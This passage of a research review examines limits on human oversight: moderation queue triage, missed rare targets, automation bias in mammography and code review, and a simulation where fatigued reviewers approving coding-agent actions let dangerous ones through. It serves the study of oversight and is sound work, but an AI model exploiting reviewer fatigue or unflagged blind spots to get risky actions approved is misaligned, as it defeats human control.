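In one simulation, the most valuable jobs were in groups A and C. Under one rule, reviewers always took jobs from A first, then B, then C. Under the other, 60% of assignments went to A and C together and 40% to B. The strict order achieved more when reviewers were scarce, because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the split did better because they reached C sooner. A ranking that works well for a short-staffed team may be wrong for a larger one. Makhijani and colleagues hide the scale of most results to protect company data, so the size of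 the difference is unknown.

### Sending fewer posts when the queue is long

Platforms often use fixed thresholds to decide which posts to send to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that the decision should also depend on the length of the review queue. They extend learning to defer to settings where review capacity is limited and changes over time. In their model, the AI decides whether each new post stays up, whether it joins the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next.

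Their algorithm, BACID, sends a post for review when:

weight × expected harm without review ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The expected harm is the average harm the AI's own decision would cause over the post's lifetime. Suppose this is 100 units and the weight is 0.05. BACID then sends the post for human review if no more than five similar posts are waiting, and otherwise keeps the AI's decision. As the queue grows, a post needs a higher expected harm to be sent.

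Lykouris and Weng measure how much more each method loses than an idealised system with the same review capacity but no delays. This excess loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant if people or the AI handle everything alone. BACID's grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay relevant 100 times as long, the limit on its excess loss rises only tenfold. In a simulation where the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, BACID's excess loss stayed close to zero, while methods that ignored the queue did much worse.

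The AI also has to learn from the reviewers' decisions, which cover only the posts it sends them. In another simulation, one type of post was harmful half the time and stayed up for a long time. A second type was harmful 95% of the time but stayed up a tenth as long. A simpler learning method filled the queue with the first type, so reviewers never saw the second and the AI never learned that it was harmful. Lykouris and Weng's method sometimes sends a post mainly because the AI needs the label, and puts it at the front of the queue. It admits only one such post at a time, so these posts don't crowd out other reviews.

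All of these results come from theory and artificial data. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes, that the platform knows how long each post will stay relevant, and that a post does harm at a constant rate throughout that time. The last assumption is a poor fit for viral posts.

### Severe harm to a few people

Ranking posts by reach can place a threat sent to one person, or an intimate image shared with a victim's classmates, too low in the queue. Such posts may get only 20 views but do far more harm than a mildly offensive joke that gets 20,000. Multiplying views by a severity score helps but may not be enough. If the threat has a severity of 50 and the joke a severity of 1, the threat still scores only 1,000 and the joke 20,000.

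The constant in Meta's formula addresses this problem. With a constant of 1,000 (an invented figure, like the severities), the threat scores 51,000 and the joke 21,000. Choosing the constant is a moral judgement about how much a severe harm to a few people matters compared with a mild harm to many, so data on views cannot determine the right value.

Ranking by how fast integrity value changes could also undo this protection, because adding a constant doesn't affect the rate of change. Avadhanula and colleagues do not explain how the deployed system reconciles the two rules. A platform could avoid the problem by giving severe cases their own queue, with reserved reviewers and a deadline. Makhijani and colleagues tested a ranking that combined a case's chance of escalating with a term that grew as the case waited. A larger waiting term led to fewer missed deadlines but slower handling of the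 escalated cases.

### Mistakes and appeals

Removing posts faster can also lead to more mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. After its January 2025 changes, Meta halved its enforcement mistakes in the US, while the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged in most areas. This suggests that many of the removals it stopped making had prevented few views of harmful content. But Meta changed several things at once, and an average over all views could hide an increase in harm to small groups.

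The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, the number of complaints about decisions, how many decisions they reversed, and the median time they took to decide. The share of appeals that succeed is easy to mistake for an error rate.

Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. On the first, users appeal 50,000 removals and the platform reverses 15,000, a reversal rate of 30%. The second has a long appeal form that discourages all but the most determined users. It receives 5,000 appeals and reverses 3,000, a rate of 60%. The two platforms made the same number of mistakes, and neither reversal rate is close to the true error rate of 10%.

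If the reversals were correct, the first platform made at least 15,000 mistakes. A sudden rise in reversals for one rule or language can also reveal a faulty classifier. But reversals provide little information about harmful posts that stayed up. Someone who reported a post can appeal a decision to leave it up, but a post that nobody reported will not lead to an appeal.

Delay matters for appeals too. If post A was harmless and the platform removed it immediately, restoring it the next day would count as a corrected mistake, even though the post would already have lost all 10,000 of its expected views.

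## How flags and workload change the reviewer

Lykouris and Weng assume that moderators never make mistakes. Most of the formulas so far make a milder assumption, that a reviewer has a fixed chance, d, of catching a problem they look at. In practice, d depends on how rare problems are, what a flagging tool has suggested, how much time the reviewer has and how hard the remaining cases look. The tool can change all of these, so a value of d from before it was introduced may be wrong afterwards.

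In the example of 1,000 items, the tool flags 18 of the 20 problems. Combined recall is 79% if the reviewer recognises 88% of the flagged problems, and 63% if they recognise 70%. Radiologists in one hospital had both recognition rates on the same set of cancers.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

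Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's screening workload under fictitious names. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where cancer was present in half. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers.

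The cancers that the clinic missed were visible to the laboratory readers. All six found seven of the 15, and at least one found each of the other eight. The settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this should have made them less careful, though people who know they are being tested may also look harder. With only 50 cancers, the clinic's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

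Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how searchers change when targets are rare. People's ability to tell targets from other items (d′) hardly changed, but they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a target, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and the true average is lower.

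Demanding more evidence when problems are rarer is partly rational, because the standard rule for setting an alarm also raises the threshold in that case. In the hospital experiment, radiologists wrongly called back 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although this difference could be chance. If this difference and the difference in missed cancers both held where 0.3% of women have cancer, radiologists would make about 130 fewer false call-backs for each extra cancer they missed. Nobody at the hospital chose this trade-off, which may or may not be a good one.

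The relevant rate for someone who reviews flags is the tool's precision. A tool with 16% precision shows its reviewer real problems eight times as often as a random sample would, which should make them more willing to believe what they see. At Aberdeen, only 0.8% of the flags pointed to cancer, so the senior readers faced about the same odds as the radiologists in Evans's clinic. If they reacted the same way, the false flags made them miss some of the true ones. This is an inference, because the experiments varied how many images contained a target, not how many flags were correct.

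Problems can still be rare in the cases left after triage. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that clearing half of all screening mammograms would raise the share with cancer among those left to read only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

The effect may also be weaker at work than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every item whether they had been right, but many reviewers learn this late or never. Without feedback, people sorting items into categories can shift the other way and accept milder examples of a category as it becomes rare. For example, a moderator who rarely sees a real threat might start to count rude posts as threats.

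### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

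| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns come from readings with a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists' unaided accuracy may have been between the two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was also simulated. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

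Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

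Suppose a tool marks 80 of 100 cancers. At these rates, unaided readers would find about 14 of the 20 unmarked cancers, and readers with the tool would find about eight. To make up for this loss, readers with the tool would have to find about six more of the 80 marked cancers than unaided readers do, a gain of about eight percentage points. An evaluation that measured only readers' performance on marked cases would leave out the loss.

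On the healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, however, the readers were right 21% of the time without AI and 39% with it, so they did not simply copy its marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, where the AI's marks had suspicion scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers. The readings with AI always came second, so practice could explain some of this improvement, but it can hardly explain the fall in sensitivity.

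False flags did mislead less experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% when they saw no marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. Experience may protect better against false flags than against missing ones, since experienced readers in Taib's study still overlooked cancers the AI had not marked. Both studies were small, though, and their tasks differed.

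People can also trust a tool too little. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots were less inclined to comply with the alert that gave more false alarms, and London's arbitrators overruled some correct flags along with many wrong ones. In code review, flags draw reviewers' attention to the flagged lines, so a reviewer may doubt the flags and still search the unflagged lines less.

### Less time for each item

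When a queue grows and the team doesn't, reviewers have less time for each item. Lijo uses a detection curve in which finding a flaw takes five minutes on average. On that curve, cutting a check from ten minutes to five lowers the chance of finding the flaw from 86% to 63%.

There is evidence of a similar loss in real work. Naito cites patent examiners who, after promotion cut their hours per application, searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones. Examiners should do better work as they become more senior, which suggests that the shorter hours caused the decline. But promotion can also change other things, such as how closely examiners are supervised, and these may explain part of the decline.

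Having less time made patent examiners more lenient, probably because refusing a patent requires evidence that takes time to find. Other reviewers may also choose whatever takes the least work, which usually means dismissing a doubtful flag or approving an AI agent's request.

A manager who counts only the errors found may not notice that reviewers are missing a larger share. If each of V outputs contains an error with probability p, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, they find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d), as Naito points out. With 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 2% and d at 90%, reviewers find 18 errors and miss two. If the number of outputs doubles and d falls to 45%, they still find 18 but miss 22.

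### Harder cases after a stricter filter

A stricter tool makes fewer false flags, but the ones that remain may be more convincing. Face recognition software, for example, scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above an adjustable threshold. A person may then check the match. Raising the threshold removes false matches between people who look only slightly alike but leaves those between people who look almost identical.

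In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how well people reject the false matches that face recognition software makes. They used four commercial algorithms with similar accuracy. For each, they took pairs of different people whose scores fell into three ranges, defined by how often the software would wrongly match two strangers at a given score threshold. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

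| False matches per comparison of different people | Share of false matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

The middle share in the table follows from the published d′ and response bias. Difficulty reduced people's ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart, whereas rarity mainly changes how much evidence they demand.

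Edakoth and colleagues' warning that stricter settings increase the risk in workflows that rely on human review holds for each remaining false match but not for the total. Suppose a system compares ten million pairs of different people. With a threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, it makes 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let about 850 through. At one in 100,000, it makes 100, and reviewers who accept 21% let about 21 through. The stricter setting therefore cuts the final errors by a factor of about 40, rather than the 100 expected if d were fixed.

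How often reviewers accepted false matches also depended on the algorithm. Judging from the published figures, in the strictest range they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from another. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' own accuracy would have missed this difference.

The experiment probably understates some difficulties of real work. All the photographs were high quality, and the reviewers did not see the software's verdict, which might have swayed them. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, and reviewers might accept a larger share of false matches if these were rarer. On the other hand, the researchers made the task harder by choosing the three most similar pairs in each range, and trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers.

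### Models of a tiring reviewer

All these findings come from real human decisions. Researchers know much less about how quickly one person's reliability falls during a long run of reviews, so they have to assume a curve for that decline when they model fatigue.

In DeCCaF, the system that Alves and colleagues designed to assign fraud cases, each analyst had a fixed error rate and never tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, credits FALCON, a learning-to-defer method that uses fatigue curves based on psychology, with dropping that assumption. Suppose a model is right on 85% of a certain kind of case, and an expert is right on 95% when fresh but only 80% after 50 cases. Sending such a case to the expert raises the chance of a correct decision by ten percentage points when the expert is fresh, but lowers it by five after 50 cases. Each case also tires the expert a little, so a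 system that accounts for fatigue should save the expert for cases where the gain is large.

Turan applied the idea to people who approve the actions of coding agents. In the simulation, software gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a person. The probability that the person catches a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and C is their capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and remains at 20% after that.

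The simulation used 125 actions, about two-thirds of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The table gives the share of these dangerous actions that went ahead, either because the software did not escalate them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
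|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in every row, but this result follows from the assumed fatigue function, which Turan says nobody measured on people. It also rests on a single set of 125 actions.

The number of requests worth skipping depends heavily on the assumed floor of 20%, the share of dangerous actions that a tired reviewer still catches. Removing one harmless request from the front of a long queue moves every later request up one place. The reviewer is then slightly less tired for each of the 40 requests in the declining stretch, and gains 2 percentage points of reliability on each, or 80 points in total. So if all mistakes are equally harmful, the software should let an early request through unreviewed when it is less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as those later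 ones. If the floor were 60%, that threshold would drop to 40%, and far fewer requests would be worth skipping.

The function also leaves out recovery, because ℓ never falls. With C at 25, five fresh reviewers who took 25 actions each would catch every dangerous action, and escalating everything would be the safest policy. The simulation is a good reason to measure how reviewers' performance changes over a session, but 64% and 72% are not targets for a real team.

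Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions, which is some evidence that the curve's direction is right. But they caught so few overall that the curve's starting point of a perfect reviewer looks too optimistic.

### What helps

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Neither forcing people to wait before they answered nor showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at eliminated it. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. This change also raised false alarms.

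Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread planted targets through the work instead. Students searched for letters among similar shapes, and after each planted target the screen showed them where it was. In one experiment, they found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, which had two kinds of target, planting only one kind made people no better at finding the other. Planting familiar bugs in a code review queue might therefore not help reviewers find unfamiliar ones.

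Planted cases also take up reviewer time. In the experiment with the 75.6% result, people searched 50 planted displays and 150 real ones. If they had used the same time to search 200 real displays with none planted, they would have found about 27 targets instead of 23. At a 75.6% success rate, planting would find as many targets only if no more than about one display in ten were planted, and planting so few might improve detection less. Planting is therefore better suited to teams that have to read everything than to teams that run out of time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

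Showing flags only after a first look is a better-supported remedy for misplaced trust. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched first and then saw the software's flags missed fewer targets overall than people who saw the flags immediately, with no increase in false alarms. Making the flags optional worked less well because few people chose to use them. US rules for computer-aided detection and Germany's safety net already put the first look before the flags. However, the reviewer has to make a full search unaided, so a team gives up time savings like those radiologists made with tomosynthesis when they could see the flags while reading.

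Warning people about the tool's mistakes takes hardly any time. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that readers who knew the software's drawbacks beforehand relied on it less and still benefited from it.

Changing the threshold is harder to get right. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce the number of cancers the AI leaves unmarked, because readers could dismiss false marks but overlooked unmarked cancers. They also want no increase in marks, because the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add more marks, so meeting both requirements takes a more accurate tool.

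There is less evidence here for breaks, though they are an obvious remedy for fatigue. Becker and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's results on planted cases could show when a break is needed, but they did not test whether breaks help. A team could test this by giving reviewers the same number of flags in either one long session or several short ones, spreading known problems evenly throughout, and comparing how many of those problems reviewers catch.

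## What AI comments do to code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment on how AI comments change a human reviewer's work.

### A controlled experiment

The 29 developers in the experiment had an average of 11 years' programming experience. They did 72 reviews of small programs (75 to 528 lines) in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. About seven in ten of these issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

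Developers completed 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, the developer worked without AI. In the second, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. In the third, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
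|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Planted issues found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. The researchers also discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, which left about 20 per condition. The experiment therefore can't show that AI comments slow reviewers down, and it was too small to rule out a modest time saving.

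GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably find more of the planted issues. But even a review that listed all of them saved no time. Developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. With that review, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote all the comments themselves.

Reviewers did find more issues per hour with the complete review. Programs had four planted issues on average, so a typical reviewer found two in 42 minutes without AI, or 2.9 an hour, and four in 57 minutes with the complete review, or 4.2 an hour. With GPT-4's review, the rate was only about 2.1 an hour. A better model may be worth having for the extra issues it catches, even if reviews take just as long. Developers who had learned over months that a tool was reliable might also check its comments faster, but they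 would risk accepting wrong ones.

GPT-4's comments seem to have made developers search less widely. Its reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working alone found half. If developers given those reviews had also found half of the remaining 58%, the total would have been about 71%. The actual total was only 50%. The issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, which would make 71% optimistic. But developers who started from an AI review also tended to stay on the lines it pointed to, while those without one commented on a greater variety of lines.

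Most of the additional issues in the AI-aided reviews were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 for the other issues that GPT-4 raised. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, including a function that wrote hexadecimal numbers in base 8 instead of base 16.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished their own. The same order protected people from missing targets in the cancer-detection experiments. They say this will not save time.

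### Later trials

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials that Meta ran in late 2024. They tested a related tool, which reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts the requested code change. The drafts were meant to help the code's author, but in the first trial reviewers saw them too, and spent about 6% longer looking at each change. Engineers' feedback suggested that reviewers felt they had to check the AI's draft before approving.

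For the second trial, Meta collapsed the drafts on the reviewer's screen but still showed them to the author. Reviewers spent only 1.2% longer than colleagues without the tool, which could easily be chance. The published p-value implies a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way, so the second trial doesn't rule out a slowdown as large as the first trial's. Collapsing the drafts was still a low-risk precaution, since authors used them about as often as before.

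In one company's test, an AI reviewer may well have moved code changes along faster, which is useful, but the result doesn't show that reviewers spent fewer minutes on them. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports the experiment, which involved more than 200 engineers at Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy that built the tool itself. According to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), the average review became 23% shorter per pull request and 40% shorter per line of code. But before the tool, a pull request at the company waited an average of 73 hours for someone to pick it up and then spent 82 hours in review. Most of those 82 hours must also have been waiting, because nobody reads one change for that long.

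*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting AI help at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten developers each reviewed one pull request with an AI review shown at the start and another with an assistant that only answered questions. The researchers included the second version partly because Tufano's team had seen reviewers narrow their search when given an AI review. The developers generally preferred getting the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But the researchers studied only the developers' opinions, not how many faults they found, so the developers may have preferred the version that makes them miss more.

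### How often developers accept AI comments

Outside experiments, researchers mostly judge AI reviewers by whether developers act on their comments. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, in 239 GitHub projects. The comments came from the two years after CodeRabbit's release in September 2023. Developers accepted 36.4%, either by changing the code or by opening a ticket to deal with the problem later. They rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion. The acceptance rate rose over the period.

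*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for three other tools, based on how many of 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects belonged to threads that someone had marked as resolved.

| Tool | Comments | Marked resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Lin and colleagues included only comments that received a reply from a developer, so their results don't show that Copilot is twice as good as CodeRabbit. CodeRabbit had written 332,693 comments in these projects, and more than 90% got no reply. Its true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if developers ignored all of those, to about 94%, if they silently acted on all of them. The sample probably leans towards rejection, because people who agree with a comment can fix the code without replying,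 while people who disagree may want to explain why.

The three tools in the second study also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned missing or faulty behaviour in the program, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's were spread over documentation, layout, alternative solutions and other matters. Across the tools, about 67% of comments on faulty behaviour led to action, compared with 74% of comments on maintainability. The mix of comments therefore explains part of Codex's lower rate, but probably not all of it.

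### What acceptance leaves out

An acceptance rate, like OpenAI's fix rate, leaves out the faults a tool missed, and it also leaves out the minutes people spent on its comments. Suppose a program has 20 serious faults. One tool makes ten comments, all about variable names, and developers accept nine. Another makes 40 comments, 16 of which identify serious faults, and developers accept those 16. The first tool has an acceptance rate of 90% and has caught none of the faults. The second has a rate of 40% and has caught 80% of them. If a wrong comment takes five minutes to reject, the second tool wastes two hours, which is a good bargain for 16 serious faults. (These numbers are invented.)

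Developers seem more likely to act on review comments that are trivial or easy to apply. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 83.7% of comments that gave no explanation, the highest rate of any group. Nearly nine in ten of these comments were about surface matters such as documentation, layout and naming. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and on 64.6% of those without one.

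A company that tunes its AI reviewer to get more comments accepted could end up with a tool that makes small, uncontroversial suggestions. CodeRabbit instead increasingly looks for faults in how programs behave. Developers rejected 35.8% of its comments about such faults as invalid, compared with 25.1% of its comments on maintainability.

The same bias could affect a filter that learns from developers' reactions. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, and the best reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76%. If that score is for predicting rejections, it is only about four points better than always predicting rejection, which would score about 72% because developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Even an accurate filter would learn what developers dislike, which includes some correct comments.

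The label "resolved" also doesn't reliably show whether the code was fixed. A developer can close a thread without fixing anything, or fix the fault and leave the thread open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under unresolved comments. The developer had accepted the suggestion in 114 of them, the code was intentional in another 112, and the AI was wrong in 67. Counting every unresolved comment as a false flag would understate the tools' precision.

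Treating an unresolved concern as resolved can be the more dangerous error. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer first reformats the code, which makes GitHub label the comment as outdated although the fault remains. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version fixes the fault completely, but a change to another part of the program then brings it back, when the thread may have been closed for weeks.

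Alenezi measured this kind of error on artificial program histories. A rule that treated a comment as resolved once the commented lines changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the fault was still present. (Copilot's resolution rate is also 72.9%, by coincidence.) A policy that stopped checking after the first successful test missed every fault that returned. Alenezi built these histories to contain partial repairs and returning faults, so the figures don't measure how often either happens in real projects.

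The proposed remedy is to keep the tests that showed the fault was gone, record which parts of the program they relied on, and rerun them whenever those parts change. In the artificial histories, this cut the rate of false "resolved" verdicts to 11% and caught 80% of the returning faults. It also needed 34% fewer test runs than repeating every test after every change. The remaining errors came from tests that were too narrow, such as a test run on −3 but not on zero. Computers do most of the repeated work, but somebody still has to check that the tests cover the whole problem.

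### Whose time counts

A tool can save time for the reviewer while taking more from the author. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves four comments on a change. The author spends eight minutes on each of three repairs and two minutes rejecting the fourth comment, 26 minutes in all. The human reviewer then has less to point out and finishes five minutes sooner. A record of reviewers' time shows a saving of five minutes, but the team as a whole has spent 21 minutes more. Only the two minutes on the wrong comment are pure waste, and the other 24 are worthwhile if the three repairs save more than that later. (Again, the times are invented.)

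Something like this may have happened at Beko, a home appliance company whose software division introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied three of its projects in *Automated Code Review In Practice*. Pull request authors had to label what they did with each comment, and they marked 73.8% as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. Yet the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

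| Project | Before the AI reviewer | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |

The comparison has no control group, and much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. Closing time also includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone worked. The second project had the opposite result, which shows how much local conditions matter. But authors certainly had more comments to deal with, because the AI left an average of 3.65 on each pull request, about 13 times as many as human reviewers did. If authors turned down 26% of the AI's comments, they had to consider and then reject about one per pull request.

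The AI's comments did not clearly replace human ones. People left 0.31 comments per pull request before they had the tool and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. AI comments may also burden authors by making reviews longer. In Tufano's experiment, the final reviews averaged 28 sentences when reviewers started from GPT-4's comments and 16 when they worked alone.

Developers may overestimate how much AI review speeds up their work. Of 22 Beko developers who answered a survey, ten thought the AI reviewer had sped up development and three thought it had slowed it down, but pull requests took longer to close in two of the three projects.

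That is a reason for caution about a much larger survey from the summer of 2026. Newman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues report answers from 2,590 developers at a multinational software company. Among those asked about AI review, 68% said it had made their reviewing faster and 11% said it had made it slower. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than others did, probably because people with the longest queues are the most likely to turn to AI for help.

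Many of these developers also described the work that AI comments create. The table shows how many ran into each problem at least half the time.

| Problem with AI review | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Comments were difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

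The last figure comes closest to measuring dismissal time, but it doesn't show how many minutes a slow comment takes, and it covers both correct and wrong comments. A tool whose comments are right but take an hour to confirm could have a high acceptance rate and still be in the slow group.

When asked which practices helped most, developers in the survey favoured having authors or AI tools check a change before it reaches a human reviewer. The author then dismisses false flags, often faster than a reviewer could, because the author already knows the code. This works less well when the author has not read the code an AI wrote for them. Nearly half of the developers said authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while about a quarter said this had become less common.

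Experienced developers may do much of the work of handling AI comments. Cynthia and colleagues found that, of the Copilot comments resolved by the author of the change, the most active fifth of each project's developers handled 78%. These developers also write a large share of the changes, so the figure doesn't prove that AI comments burden them unfairly. But if their time is the scarcest on the project, an average over the whole team will understate how much scarce time the comments take up.

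### Human comments spread thinner

People are commenting less on each line of code while AI comments multiply. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. They counted human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines, among changes that a person had reviewed. By June 2026, the rate for changes with traces of AI use had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level. The rate for other changes had fallen to 46%, although some of those changes probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

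The share of changes that received any human review fell much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI use. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and at times fewer than 30% in the later period.

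The fall in comments per line seems to come mainly from the growth in code. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. At 36–46% of the old rate of human comments per line, that much code would receive about as many human comments as before, or up to 30% more. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. Reviewers appear to comment about as much as they used to, which is what Naito's model of a fixed review capacity would predict.

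Review can be just as good with fewer comments per line, because AI tools may remove small faults before a person looks, and AI-written code may use more lines for the same job. In the survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, which could produce fewer but more valuable comments. But 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and only 19% said this had become less common. For code that trains or controls AI systems, Bodkin and colleagues consider the loss of human understanding a safety risk in itself. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI help, and halt its development if nobody can explain it.

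### When repair time runs out

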